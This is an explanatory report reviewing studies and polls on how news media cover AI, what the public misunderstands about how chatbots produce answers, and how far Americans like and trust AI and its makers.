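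The outlets also rarely questioned whether AI was the best way to solve the problems companies proposed to use it for, from cancer to coffee delivery. Brennen pointed out that news organisations had been cutting their specialist science and technology reporting. A general reporter working from a press release on deadline can't easily challenge a company's technical claims.

In related work, the same team argued that British coverage encouraged people to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that could solve almost any problem. Using the word "AI" for both running shoes and cancer research probably helped create that impression. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination, privacy and other ethical questions.

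### How much "AI" coverage is about LLMs?

Estimates vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Igor Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published from six months before ChatGPT's release to six months after. The monthly average rose just over sixfold, from 132 articles to 842, although the researchers report a tenfold increase in their abstract. At most outlets, between 50% and 75% of the articles published after the release mentioned ChatGPT.

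Both results are probably too high. The researchers found their articles by searching each site for "AI", "ChatGPT" and "Machine Learning". The search for "ChatGPT" was bound to find articles that mentioned it, and almost none from before ChatGPT existed. Coverage certainly grew a great deal, but the method exaggerates both the growth and ChatGPT's share of it.

A much larger study gives a far lower figure. Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, examined 18,032 English-language articles about AI published between 2022 and 2024 by 15 outlets in Europe, Asia and North America. Only about 9% centred on LLMs. ChatGPT appeared in 82.5% of those articles, Google's Bard or Gemini in 15.7% and Anthropic's Claude in 2.5%.

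An article about chip exports may mention ChatGPT once without being about LLMs, which explains much of the gap between the two studies. The larger sample also includes eleven months before ChatGPT's release, so the share for a typical month in 2023 was probably above 9%. Still, the finding that half of AI articles mention ChatGPT does not mean that half of AI coverage is about chatbots.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) found 293,729 articles on generative AI in mainstream European online media between January 2022 and July 2025. This more recent count doesn't settle the question, because calculating generative AI's share of AI coverage would require a matching count of all articles about AI.

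Ryazanov and colleagues also noticed, while reading sentences by hand, that journalists often used "AI" and "ChatGPT" interchangeably. Across the whole sample, however, the two words played different roles. ChatGPT mostly appeared in sentences about communication, where somebody asked it something or it replied. "AI" appeared more often as a tool, a product or a subject of research, and its mix of roles hardly changed after November 2022. They concluded that ChatGPT had broadened the term "AI" by adding new meanings, instead of taking it over. This matches Americans' answers to Pew's first-association question.

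Reporters prefer the everyday word for the product to the technical one. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) counted "chatbot" or "chatbots" 180 times in New York Times articles from January to March 2024. "Large language models" and "natural language processing" appeared fewer than 20 times. Barakat considers this wording vague and thinks it helps technology companies keep their power. That seems harsh, since "chatbot" describes ChatGPT accurately and readers know the word. It becomes misleading when a reporter uses it for AI in general.

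### Who gets quoted?

Barakat found that 67% of the people quoted in the New York Times sample worked in the commercial technology industry, twice the share of industry sources in the 2018 British study. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. The reporters called people from the industry "AI experts", but called a professor at Berkeley an "outside expert".

These figures don't show that industry's share doubled in six years. Barakat covered one newspaper for three months and doesn't report how many articles the sample contained. One was about a court dismissing a lawsuit by X, formerly Twitter, against a group that studies hate speech, so the sample included stories only loosely connected to AI. Barakat also works for The Maybe, a firm that studies the politics of technology and wants the press to quote a wider range of people. Counting quotations also doesn't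 separate executives promoting a product from those answering an accusation.

The most careful study of who speaks in news coverage of AI covers the two years that ended just before ChatGPT's release. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) searched one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. They found 2,594 print articles containing the full phrase "artificial intelligence" in English or German. They excluded 39% of these because they mentioned AI only in passing, for instance to say what business a company was in.

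Eleven trained coders marked each interpretation of AI in the remaining 1,588 articles and recorded who offered it. The researchers also used software to identify the people and organisations that were the subjects of sentences.

| Who speaks about AI | Human coders | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Experts outside science | 6.3% | Almost none |
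| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The human coders' results are more reliable here, because a politician can be the subject of a sentence without saying anything about AI. By their count, business people made up 36% of the speakers other than journalists, slightly more than scientists, at 31%.

Journalists' large share of the interpretations makes it harder to say that newspapers repeat the industry's account. Most of the time, newspapers interpreted AI in the reporter's own words instead of quoting a company. Some of those interpretations may still have come from press releases, but a coder who sees only the printed article can't tell which ones.

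In the articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected, words for leaders and leadership, such as "CEO" and "president", made up about 70% more of the language around AI after ChatGPT's release. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT, a commercial product, worsened industry's dominance of the debate. But their count combines company heads with heads of government, so it can't show which group gained more.

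A newer American study, Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* (2026), analysed articles in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. The articles most often discussed the technology's effects on society and the economy. When they dealt with ethical problems, they held society responsible for causing or solving those problems more often than they held individuals responsible. The coverage doesn't seem to simply blame careless users, but blaming society in general can also understate the responsibility of particular companies.

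### Is the tone promotional, alarmed or critical?

Whether news coverage repeats the industry's account depends heavily on the type of story. Articles about business and health are mostly favourable. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) examined 498 Danish articles about AI in the country's companies and rated 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. A third of the articles focused mainly on companies' strategy and positioning. The balance is unsurprising, because companies like to tell reporters about projects that are going well. The sample also left out stories with no link to Danish companies, which would include many about deepfakes or cheating at school.

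Health coverage shows the same tendency. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, compared how news articles, press releases about research, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit described LLMs in health between December 2022 and December 2024. They collected 62,783 items by keyword and used an LLM to help remove irrelevant ones, which left 21,773. The tone was generally positive and became more so. Most items described a single event or case without discussing wider consequences. The risks mentioned usually concerned wrong or unreliable information, and the items rarely explained that an LLM generates new text instead of looking up an answer.

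In this study, news articles and research press releases concentrated on medical uses and were more likely than TikTok and Reddit posts to place them in a wider context. The TikTok and Reddit posts paid more attention to wellbeing and mental health, varied more in how human they made the systems sound, and were less likely to mention risks. If people underestimate the risks of asking a chatbot for medical advice, uncritical news coverage may not be the main reason.

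General news articles presented AI as a danger more often after ChatGPT's release. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of articles with language about danger, crime, weapons or deception rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Words for warnings became three times as common. Two of the researchers read 200 sentences with such language from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. In many of the earlier sentences, AI played a neutral role or protected people from some other danger.

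Much of this increase came from mentions of specific harms, such as e-mail fraud, exam cheating and chatbots' effects on users' mental health. Mentions of vague threats from "AI" also roughly doubled as a share of the sentences. Still, more than half of the later articles contained none of the danger-related language, and the study ended only six months after the release. These results don't contradict the positive tone that others found, because an article can describe a product favourably and include a warning near the end.

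*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), which covers articles about LLMs from 703 outlets, also shows that tone varied by subject, with coverage optimistic overall but more reserved about regulation and security. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies of how news covers AI in general, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and emphasized economics.

Large studies like these often use software to classify tone, which it can misjudge. Zai and colleagues compared human coders with software on the same articles. Both found that articles most often presented AI in terms of practical progress, but the human coders mostly classified those passages as being about benefits, while the software mostly classified them as being about dangers. The software worked from groups of words that tend to occur together, so it could miss a writer's position. For example, even a favourable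 article about a tool that detects cancer contains many gloomy words.

### When is coverage independent of the industry?

An article's alarm about AI is poor evidence that the reporter has questioned the industry's claims, because AI companies issue warnings too. On May 30, 2023, the day before the Ryazanov sample ended, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A journalist who reported it was both alarming readers and passing on the industry's view. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whom Nielsen discusses, argues that stories about extinction draw attention away from present problems such as discrimination and AI's energy use. Others take the risk seriously on its merits, and a company's warning can still be right.

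Investigative reporting is better evidence that news coverage doesn't always repeat the industry's account. The Information, for example, questioned the start-up Nate's use of AI nearly three years before prosecutors charged its founder. A content analysis, however, would count that article the same as a rewritten press release. Counts of tone and sources also don't record whether a reporter checked a claim, so they are likely to understate the importance of a few good investigations, though they do show that such work is a small part of what people see.

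Reporting on exaggerated claims can spread them. Vicsek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disappointment or hype* that the news media help people recognise hype about technology but can also contribute to it.

Human-like wording may also reflect the industry's influence, but the evidence is mixed. Nguyen and Wischnewski found that 45.5% of the articles centred on LLMs presented them as acting on their own, but only 8.8% described them as having a mind, for example by saying that they think. None described them as having feelings. Some of this language repeated companies' claims, some was a convenient way to explain a system, and some was hostile, as when writers called chatbots "bullshitters". Only about 6% of the sentences that had an LLM as their subject explicitly denied that it could act or think in this way.

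Some of the human-like language in news coverage of AI comes from scientists rather than from companies' marketing departments. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites research showing that computer scientists have increasingly used such language in their papers, and that news coverage then amplifies it.

### Robots and glowing brains

Pictures may preserve older ideas of AI even when the article is about a chatbot. Nielsen mentions articles illustrated with the T-600, a robot from the *Terminator* films. Glowing brains and white humanoid robots are so familiar that a project called Better Images of AI supplies free alternatives. Barakat's article uses one of them.

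There is little evidence about how common such pictures are or how they affect readers. Ryazanov and colleagues, for example, collected only text. Some Americans named robots and science fiction first in Pew's survey, and films could explain those answers just as well as the pictures could. A fair test of the pictures' effect would be to show people the same article with different pictures.

News outlets have also run stories about pictures generated by AI. Before ChatGPT, a common type showed what an image generator "thinks" a celebrity will look like at 50 or 60. Ryazanov and colleagues found that these stories accounted for more than a fifth of the sentences describing AI in human-like terms in the earlier period. In a sample from the later period, the share was between 5% and 9%, as stories about what chatbots "said" took their place.

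### What readers take from it

Content analysis can show what journalists published, but not what people came to believe. Most studies count every article once, however many people read it. Ryazanov and colleagues chose the most visited websites, but this helps only a little, because someone who visits a site for football results may never open an article about AI.

In their count, the share of sentences about AI that described it as thinking or speaking fell from 3.22% to 2.33% after ChatGPT's release. But the number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011 because there were so many more articles. People who read only about AI would therefore have seen this language less often than before, while people who read the news in general would have seen it more often.

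When coverage and public opinion change together, the coverage may not have caused the change in opinion. Google searches for "AI" and the number of articles both rose after ChatGPT came out, and editors commission more stories about whatever their readers are looking up. Many readers were also trying ChatGPT themselves, so they could compare the coverage with their own experience.

The usual theory of media influence, agenda-setting, holds that the press has more influence over which topics people think about than over what they think of them. On that theory, heavy coverage could help explain why more Americans say they have heard a lot about AI, but not what they take it to be. Researchers could test whether coverage also shapes that understanding by tracking what individuals read over several months and asking them before and after what "AI" means to them. Experiments that give people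 different versions of the same text can better isolate the effect of wording, but they usually measure it within minutes, while people follow the news for years.

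## What do people get wrong about how AI works and what it can do?

Most Americans know what a chatbot does, but in 2025 fewer than three in ten picked the right description of how it produces an answer. People also tend to trust fluent answers too much, while some assume AI can't do things that the best systems can already do. Mistakes about what AI can do are harder to measure than mistakes about how it works, because AI can change a great deal by the time anyone reads a survey's results.

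Nearly all the evidence is about chatbots and the LLMs behind them, so "AI" has that narrow meaning in most of these surveys. Failing to recognise that a spam filter uses AI is a different kind of mistake.

### What people think a chatbot is doing

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling company Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults and weighted the answers to match the population. Searchlight reported that 45% thought a tool like ChatGPT looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. The published analysis was mostly about attitudes to AI, but Searchlight also released the full dataset. The education researcher Punya Mishra used it in *How do people think AI works?* (2026) to work out how people answered the other factual questions.

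| Question | Most accurate answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games: 5%; control robots: 5%; manage spreadsheets: 4% |
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote rules: 33%; people typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
| What is it doing when it replies? | Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned: 28% | Looking up the exact answer in a database: 45%; following a script: 21%; passing on a human's answer: 6% |
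| What is a "hallucination"? | AI making something up: 51% | AI creating images in its mind: 21%; AI getting overwhelmed by questions: 18% |

The 28% who answered correctly is barely more than the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among four answers. But people weren't guessing blindly, or the three wrong answers would have been about equally popular. The shares for the question about replies add up to 100%, which leaves no separate share for people who weren't sure. Some of the 45% had presumably never thought about the matter and picked the answer that sounded most like a computer.

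Using chatbots didn't seem to help people understand how they produce replies. Among regular users, 27% chose the right answer about replies and 44% chose the database. This makes sense, because a reply looks the same on the screen however the software produced it. Frequent users did better on the question of how AI learns to write, as did college graduates and younger people. They may have learned this from news about authors and publishers suing AI companies for training models on their work.

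The last question tested whether people knew a piece of jargon, so the answers don't quite support Mishra's conclusion that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a book may still not know that the industry calls this a hallucination. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 52% answered correctly, compared with 49% of users, but the difference is within the survey's margin of error.

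### How a chatbot produces a reply

Developers first train an LLM to predict text. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a passage, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Developers then train it further, using examples of good answers and people's ratings of its replies. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin stresses that this later stage changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. A chatbot's politeness is therefore not a removable filter over a neutral model, although many products also have separate safety filters.

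The developers then freeze the weights. When somebody sends a message, the rest happens in a loop:

1. The chatbot's software puts together a text called the context. It contains the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the new message and sometimes notes saved from earlier conversations.
2. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token.
3. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, often with some randomness, so the same question can get different replies.
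4. The software adds that token to the context and goes back to step 2, until the reply is complete.

A language model answers a question by predicting likely words, not by looking up a stored answer. If someone asks who wrote *Middlemarch* and the reply has reached "*Middlemarch* is a novel by George", the model assigns nearly all the probability to "Eliot" because the training text linked the title and the name many times. If someone asks who wrote an obscure pamphlet on the history of a village, the model uses the same procedure, and a plausible but wrong name may come out as the most likely. The wrong answer can therefore sound just as confident as the right one. Developers can train a model to say when it doesn't know, but this only partly works.

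Most current chatbots can do more than continue a text from memory. A model can produce a search request, which the software sends to a search engine. The software adds the resulting pages to the model's context before the model writes its reply. Models can also request calculations or run programs in the same way. By repeating this process, a system can work through a long job, though each step still consists of predicting tokens, as Zhicheng Lin points out.

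The belief that a chatbot looks up the answer is now partly right. It was wrong when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which couldn't search the web, but a chatbot asked today for last night's football results will usually look for them. People are still wrong to imagine an exact answer stored in a database, because the chatbot finds pages and then writes a new text about them, which may misreport what they say. Someone who believes in the database has no reason to check the links, which are there so that readers can compare the answer with its sources.

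### Where the wrong answers come from

People seem to be explaining ChatGPT with what they know of older technology, since each wrong answer in the Searchlight survey fairly describes some other system. ELIZA, the expert systems of the 1980s and many of the customer service bots that people met before ChatGPT ran on hand-written rules. The 6% who imagined a human behind the screen would have been right about the shopping app Nate, if the US authorities' allegations are true.

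Search engines probably encourage the idea that AI looks up its answers in a database, because they show AI summaries where people are used to finding things a computer has looked up. The AI does draw on search results to write these summaries. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 65% of US adults said they came across them at least sometimes, including 45% who said often or extremely often, while 13% weren't sure.

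People see far more AI writing than explanations of AI. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) draws on a month of browsing records from 900 US adults. About six in ten visited a search page with an AI summary in March 2025, but visits to anything more detailed about AI were relatively rare.

The answers that count as correct are simplifications too. "People typed in answers to millions of questions" is a poor account of how a model first learns to write, but developers do use human-written answers in later training. Although "guessing what words should come next" describes each step of a reply, it can suggest that a chatbot is no more than a phone's predictive text. Zhicheng Lin lists "just autocomplete" among six common misconceptions about LLMs because it treats how developers trained the model as a full description of the finished product.

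People who work with text for a living make similar mistakes. In April 2026, the academic publisher SAGE was warning authors that an LLM's knowledge might be wrong or incomplete because its training data stopped in a particular year. That was a good warning in January 2023. Zhicheng Lin argues that when a chatbot can search the web, the gaps depend as much on what it finds and whether anyone verifies it as on when its training data ends.

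Some people mistakenly assume that a chatbot remembers everything they tell it, and others that it remembers nothing. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so it doesn't learn from the conversation at the time. But the software may save notes for later conversations, and the company may keep a record and train a future model on it. Whether it is safe to tell a chatbot a secret therefore depends on the product and its settings. Lin's article classifies such mistakes and cites some studies of users, but it doesn't estimate how many people make each mistake.

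### Trusting a fluent answer

Mishra suspects that people who picture a chatbot as a database will trust it too much. That is plausible, but how people picture a chatbot doesn't show how much they trust its answers, which experiments on trust measure more directly.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people LLMs' answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People tended to overestimate the answers' accuracy. They were more confident when the explanation was longer, even though the extra length didn't make the answer more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how confident the model was, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

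This is good evidence that people judge answers partly by how they sound. It is weaker evidence of how much people overrate chatbots today, because models have improved. Someone who expects 80% of answers to be right is too trusting if 60% are right and too suspicious if 95% are. Even if people no longer overrate chatbots, they could still assume that longer answers are more accurate.

Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found across several studies that people who know less about AI are generally more open to using it. Differences in how capable people thought AI was didn't explain this result, so it isn't further evidence that people overestimate AI. People who knew less were more likely to find AI magical and to feel awe when it did things that seem to need human qualities. The link between knowing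 less and being open to AI was weaker for tasks that don't seem to need those qualities.

Tully and colleagues suggest that companies may benefit from aiming their products at people who know less about AI, and that explaining the technology could make it less appealing. Companies would then have a reason to leave some of it unexplained, though they may not act on it. However, frequent users in the Searchlight survey knew more than others about how AI learns to write. Openness to using AI is different from actual use, and education and work affect both.

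### Thought, consciousness and creativity

In 2022 a Google engineer said publicly that the company's LaMDA language model was sentient, meaning that it could feel. Most specialists dismissed the claim. Loakman and Chenghua Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compare what specialists and other people think about such questions. Their 2025 survey had 76 usable responses from people who research or develop AI and 212 from members of the public.

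About half of all respondents strongly rejected the idea that AI models are or will become capable of thought and consciousness. The two groups differed more on whether AI will ever need legal protections like human rights. Among the practitioners, 42% strongly rejected this, 17% rejected it less strongly and 21% were neutral, which leaves about a fifth who leaned towards agreeing. So some people who know how the machines work also believe that they are or could become conscious.

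We can't tell from the figures how common these beliefs are. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. Most respondents were European, more than half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30% of the "public" group worked in other parts of the technology industry. The published results also combine beliefs about thought with beliefs about consciousness, and beliefs about AI now with beliefs about AI in the future. Someone might well accept that a chatbot thinks, in the sense of working through a problem, but deny that it feels anything.

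Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, asked 300 US residents whether ChatGPT has experiences such as feelings and sensations. About two-thirds allowed at least some possibility that it does, and people who used it more were more inclined to think so. But that two-thirds includes anyone who thinks the chance is tiny, and many philosophers would also not put it at exactly zero.

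Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, so a survey can show that people disagree with most specialists about whether AI is conscious, but it can't show that they are wrong, as it can when people say a human writes each answer. Still, a confident belief that ChatGPT has feelings goes well beyond the evidence. Fluent talk about feelings is what one would expect from a model trained on human writing, whether or not it feels anything.

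In Loakman and Lin's survey, the public and practitioners differed far more over creativity than over consciousness. Among the public, 74% strongly rejected the idea that AI models can be creative, compared with 32% of practitioners. Both groups mostly doubted that AI could make art. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners are more willing to call any new and unusual idea creative, while others expect intention or lived experience behind it.

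If creativity means producing new ideas that turn out to be good, the 74% were underestimating AI, and the evidence against them was overwhelming by late 2026. That November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859. The proof isn't evidence against the 74% if creativity requires someone who means something by the work. The survey results don't show which respondents doubted what AI could produce and which just wouldn't call it creative.

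### What people think AI can already do

The largest survey of beliefs about AI's current abilities comes from Anthropic. In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States and Puerto Rico from its online panel. Participants rated how well an AI tool could perform each of 14 workplace tasks today. Anthropic's *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (2026) reports that 75% thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, the highest share for any task, and 44% thought so for service and support, the lowest.

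So most people don't dismiss AI as a toy. It is harder to say whether they overrate it, because "research" could mean comparing hotels or designing a drug trial. Service and support probably scored low because of people's experience with companies' automated helplines. They may be right about those helplines and still underrate what a current LLM could do in the same job. Anthropic kept people who answered "don't know" in the total, so the 44% doesn't mean that the other 56% thought AI was worse than humans.

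Anthropic ran another pair of surveys in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 10,980 US adults with those of 1,334 people at a company that builds AI, Anthropic's own employees. The details of the method come from *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report. Both groups saw eight tasks, from writing an everyday e-mail to making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and said when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. They were asked to consider only what was technically possible, not whether employers would use it.

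The public and Anthropic's staff largely agreed about what AI could already do. This is fairly strong evidence that most Americans don't badly underestimate today's AI, because if they did, their answers would probably fall well short of the staff's. But the company Morning Consult drew the public sample from people who had signed up for online surveys, which leaves out adults who don't use the internet. The researchers also left out people who answered "don't know", who made up between 12% and 21% of the public depending on the question. Both groups could also be wrong, and employees may have been thinking of models that Anthropic hadn't released.

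Some people do underestimate AI, and one likely reason is how they use it. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the technology as underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. This is two journalists' impression, but it fits how most people encounter AI. Someone who uses a free chatbot to rewrite e-mails sees little that it couldn't have done two years earlier, because the task is too simple to show what a better model can do, while a programmer who gives AI a large project notices the improvements.

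Sacher and colleagues' results also show differences in experience. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Both groups could be right, since AI may save more time on writing software than on the work most Americans do.

### What people expect by 2030

The groups disagreed sharply about what AI would be able to do by 2030. Sacher and colleagues report that 39% of US adults expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 91% of Anthropic staff. They also report that more than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The average estimate, according to Park, was 28% among the workers and 75% among the staff.

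The gap in predictions about people's own work partly reflects differences in their jobs. A roofer who says 10% and a programmer who says 90% may both turn out to be right. The question about a Nobel-level discovery doesn't have this problem, because everyone was predicting the same event. But the 39% excludes people who answered "don't know". Counting them would lower it to between 31% and 34%, if their share on this question was in the usual range. Anthropic's Public Record includes such people in its percentages, so results from the company's two surveys aren't directly comparable.

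American adults' expectations weren't low by historical standards. The researchers entered each person's answers into an economic model and calculated what they implied for US economic growth in 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Growth of 5.4% would be about twice what Americans are used to, and few respondents would probably have named that figure if asked directly. The calculation depends as much on the model's assumptions as on people's beliefs.

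Anthropic's employees know a great deal about AI. Park reports that Sacher and colleagues chose them because they build and use advanced AI every day, so their answers show how the people closest to the technology see its future. There are still several reasons not to treat those answers as the right ones, or the distance between the groups as a measure of public ignorance.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now a $1 trillion public company. A valuation that high rests on the expectation that AI will become much more powerful, so employees who own shares have a financial interest in believing it. People who expected slow progress were also less likely to join the company, so the staff would probably have given high answers even before they started work there. Outside companies ran the polling, which makes it unlikely that the public figures are skewed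 in Anthropic's favour, but Anthropic still chose the questions and the group to compare the public with.

Working conditions at Anthropic are also unlike those almost anywhere else. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents worked six hours interactively with staff for every hour the employees worked. Employees may therefore see what is coming earlier than others do, but they may also overestimate how easily AI will spread to laboratories and hospitals, where people can't check a result by running a program. The survey was an unweighted internal poll, and the researchers say the answers are not the company's plans or official forecasts.

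The two groups differed mainly in how fast they thought AI would improve, and Sacher and colleagues attribute this to different experience of it. They doubt that the groups have different theories of how the economy works, because in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the connection was about equally strong. If experience explains the gap, the public's expectations should rise as more people use capable systems. Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September 2026, and 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% a month earlier. This answer changed the most, so some of the rise may be chance.

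### How to mark a belief that keeps changing

Many mistaken beliefs about AI were right when people formed them. In early 2023, it was about right to say that chatbots could help programmers only with small pieces of code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people used early chatbots to produce short snippets, which they copied into a text editor. Agents now write and run code themselves, and can hand hours of work to other agents. A person who tried ChatGPT in 2023, formed a sensible opinion of it and hasn't looked since would now be badly wrong about what AI can do.

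Measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, show how quickly such opinions go out of date. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the estimate was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports up to 27 hours for public models on newer and harder tasks. Task length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

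At that pace, it more than triples in six months, which is how long Anthropic took to publish its Public Record survey after the last interview. Comparing the answers with what AI could do on the day of publication would have made the public look worse informed than it was.

A fair assessment would therefore judge people's answers by what AI could do on the date they answered. It would also consider which system they had in mind, because the best model on sale can do things that the free chatbot on someone's phone can't. It would need a standard of success too. METR's figure refers to tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. Whether someone is right to say that AI can't be left alone with a day's work may depend on whether it has to succeed every time or only on a good attempt.

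The table applies this to several beliefs, taking the best chatbots and agents available to the public at each date.

| Belief | January 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | Wrong | Still wrong, though many chatbots search the web before they write |
| It can't know about anything that happened after its training | Right for ChatGPT | Wrong for chatbots that can search |
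| With code, it can only write short pieces for a person to copy and run | Roughly right | Wrong |
| It sometimes makes things up | Right | Right |
| It is conscious | No agreed test | No agreed test |
| It will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | Too early to say | Too early to say |

Survey questions about how AI works stay useful longer than questions about what it can do. A survey company could repeat most of Searchlight's questions for years if it reworded the option about looking things up. Questions about AI's abilities would need updating every few months, and answers from different years would be hard to compare unless the tasks stayed the same.

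In August 2026, Anthropic's pollsters asked Americans whether AI would make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and most who gave an answer didn't expect it to. Three months later, people working alongside AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. This doesn't settle the pollsters' question, because people contributed to the proof and there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. But it does make the majority's forecast look worse, since few Nobel Prizes have gone to work on a problem that had defeated so many people for so long, and there were still four years to go.

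## Do people like and trust what they call AI?

On balance, Americans don't like or trust what they call AI. In the best surveys, more of them expect AI to do harm than good, and few trust the companies that make it. Yet about half use chatbots, and most expect AI to help medical research, so their low opinion of "AI" doesn't extend to everything the word covers. People in several Asian and African countries view AI much more favourably.

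### Five ways of asking

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026. It uses only surveys that recruit people at random, because panels that anyone can join may be badly skewed. In one such open panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's randomly recruited panel.

The table shows four of the five surveys. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

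| Survey | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited | 37% | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Gallup, May | Harm or good to society | 39% more harm | 52% | 9% more good |
| Annenberg, June–July | Impact on the US over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% more harm | Not offered | 34% more good |

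In the fifth survey, which Ipsos ran in October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

Many people take a middle answer when they can. Quinnipiac didn't offer one, and its positive share was almost four times Pew's or Gallup's, while its negative share was only slightly above Pew's. Among people who picked a side, 85% were negative in Pew's survey and 81% in Gallup's, but only 62% in Quinnipiac's. Perhaps many people in the middle lean positive when they have to choose. But Quinnipiac also asked about something more personal and did it by telephone, so the difference may have other causes. A pollster could find out by offering the middle answer to a random half of one sample.

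Pew's wording also makes people weigh concern against excitement, though they can feel both. Quinnipiac asked about the two separately and found 80% at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both.

Polls disagree on whether Americans view AI favourably. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports a HarrisX poll from July in which 56% of registered voters were favourable and 36% unfavourable. An NBC News poll in early March found 26% favourable and 46% negative, according to The Washington Times (2026). In the NBC poll 28% took neither side, compared with 8% in the HarrisX poll, which may explain some of the difference in favourable views. But with fewer people in the middle, HarrisX should also have found a higher unfavourable share than NBC, and its share was ten points lower. That must be due to differences in the samples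 or the rest of the questionnaire, or to a real change in opinion.

Opinions of AI can also change quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. In between, President Trump hosted technology executives and signed an order officially renaming AI "Super Intelligence", but 59% said they had heard little or nothing about this.

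Roser's conclusion is still the best supported, because the surveys with the soundest samples are all consistent with it. It is much less certain how negative Americans are.

### Trust in the companies and in the answers

Pew's February 2026 survey, which asked what first comes to mind, also asked what effect people expected AI to have over the next 20 years. Gottfried and colleagues report that 16% of adults expected a positive effect on society, 40% a negative one, and 31% equal amounts of both. Adults were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 23% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one. Most (63%) thought AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said it was advancing too quickly, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

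In the same Pew survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% said the same of the government.

The result was even starker in Anthropic's Public Record survey, where only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. As an AI company, Anthropic had little to gain from publishing this, but its sample came from an online panel of the kind Roser left out.

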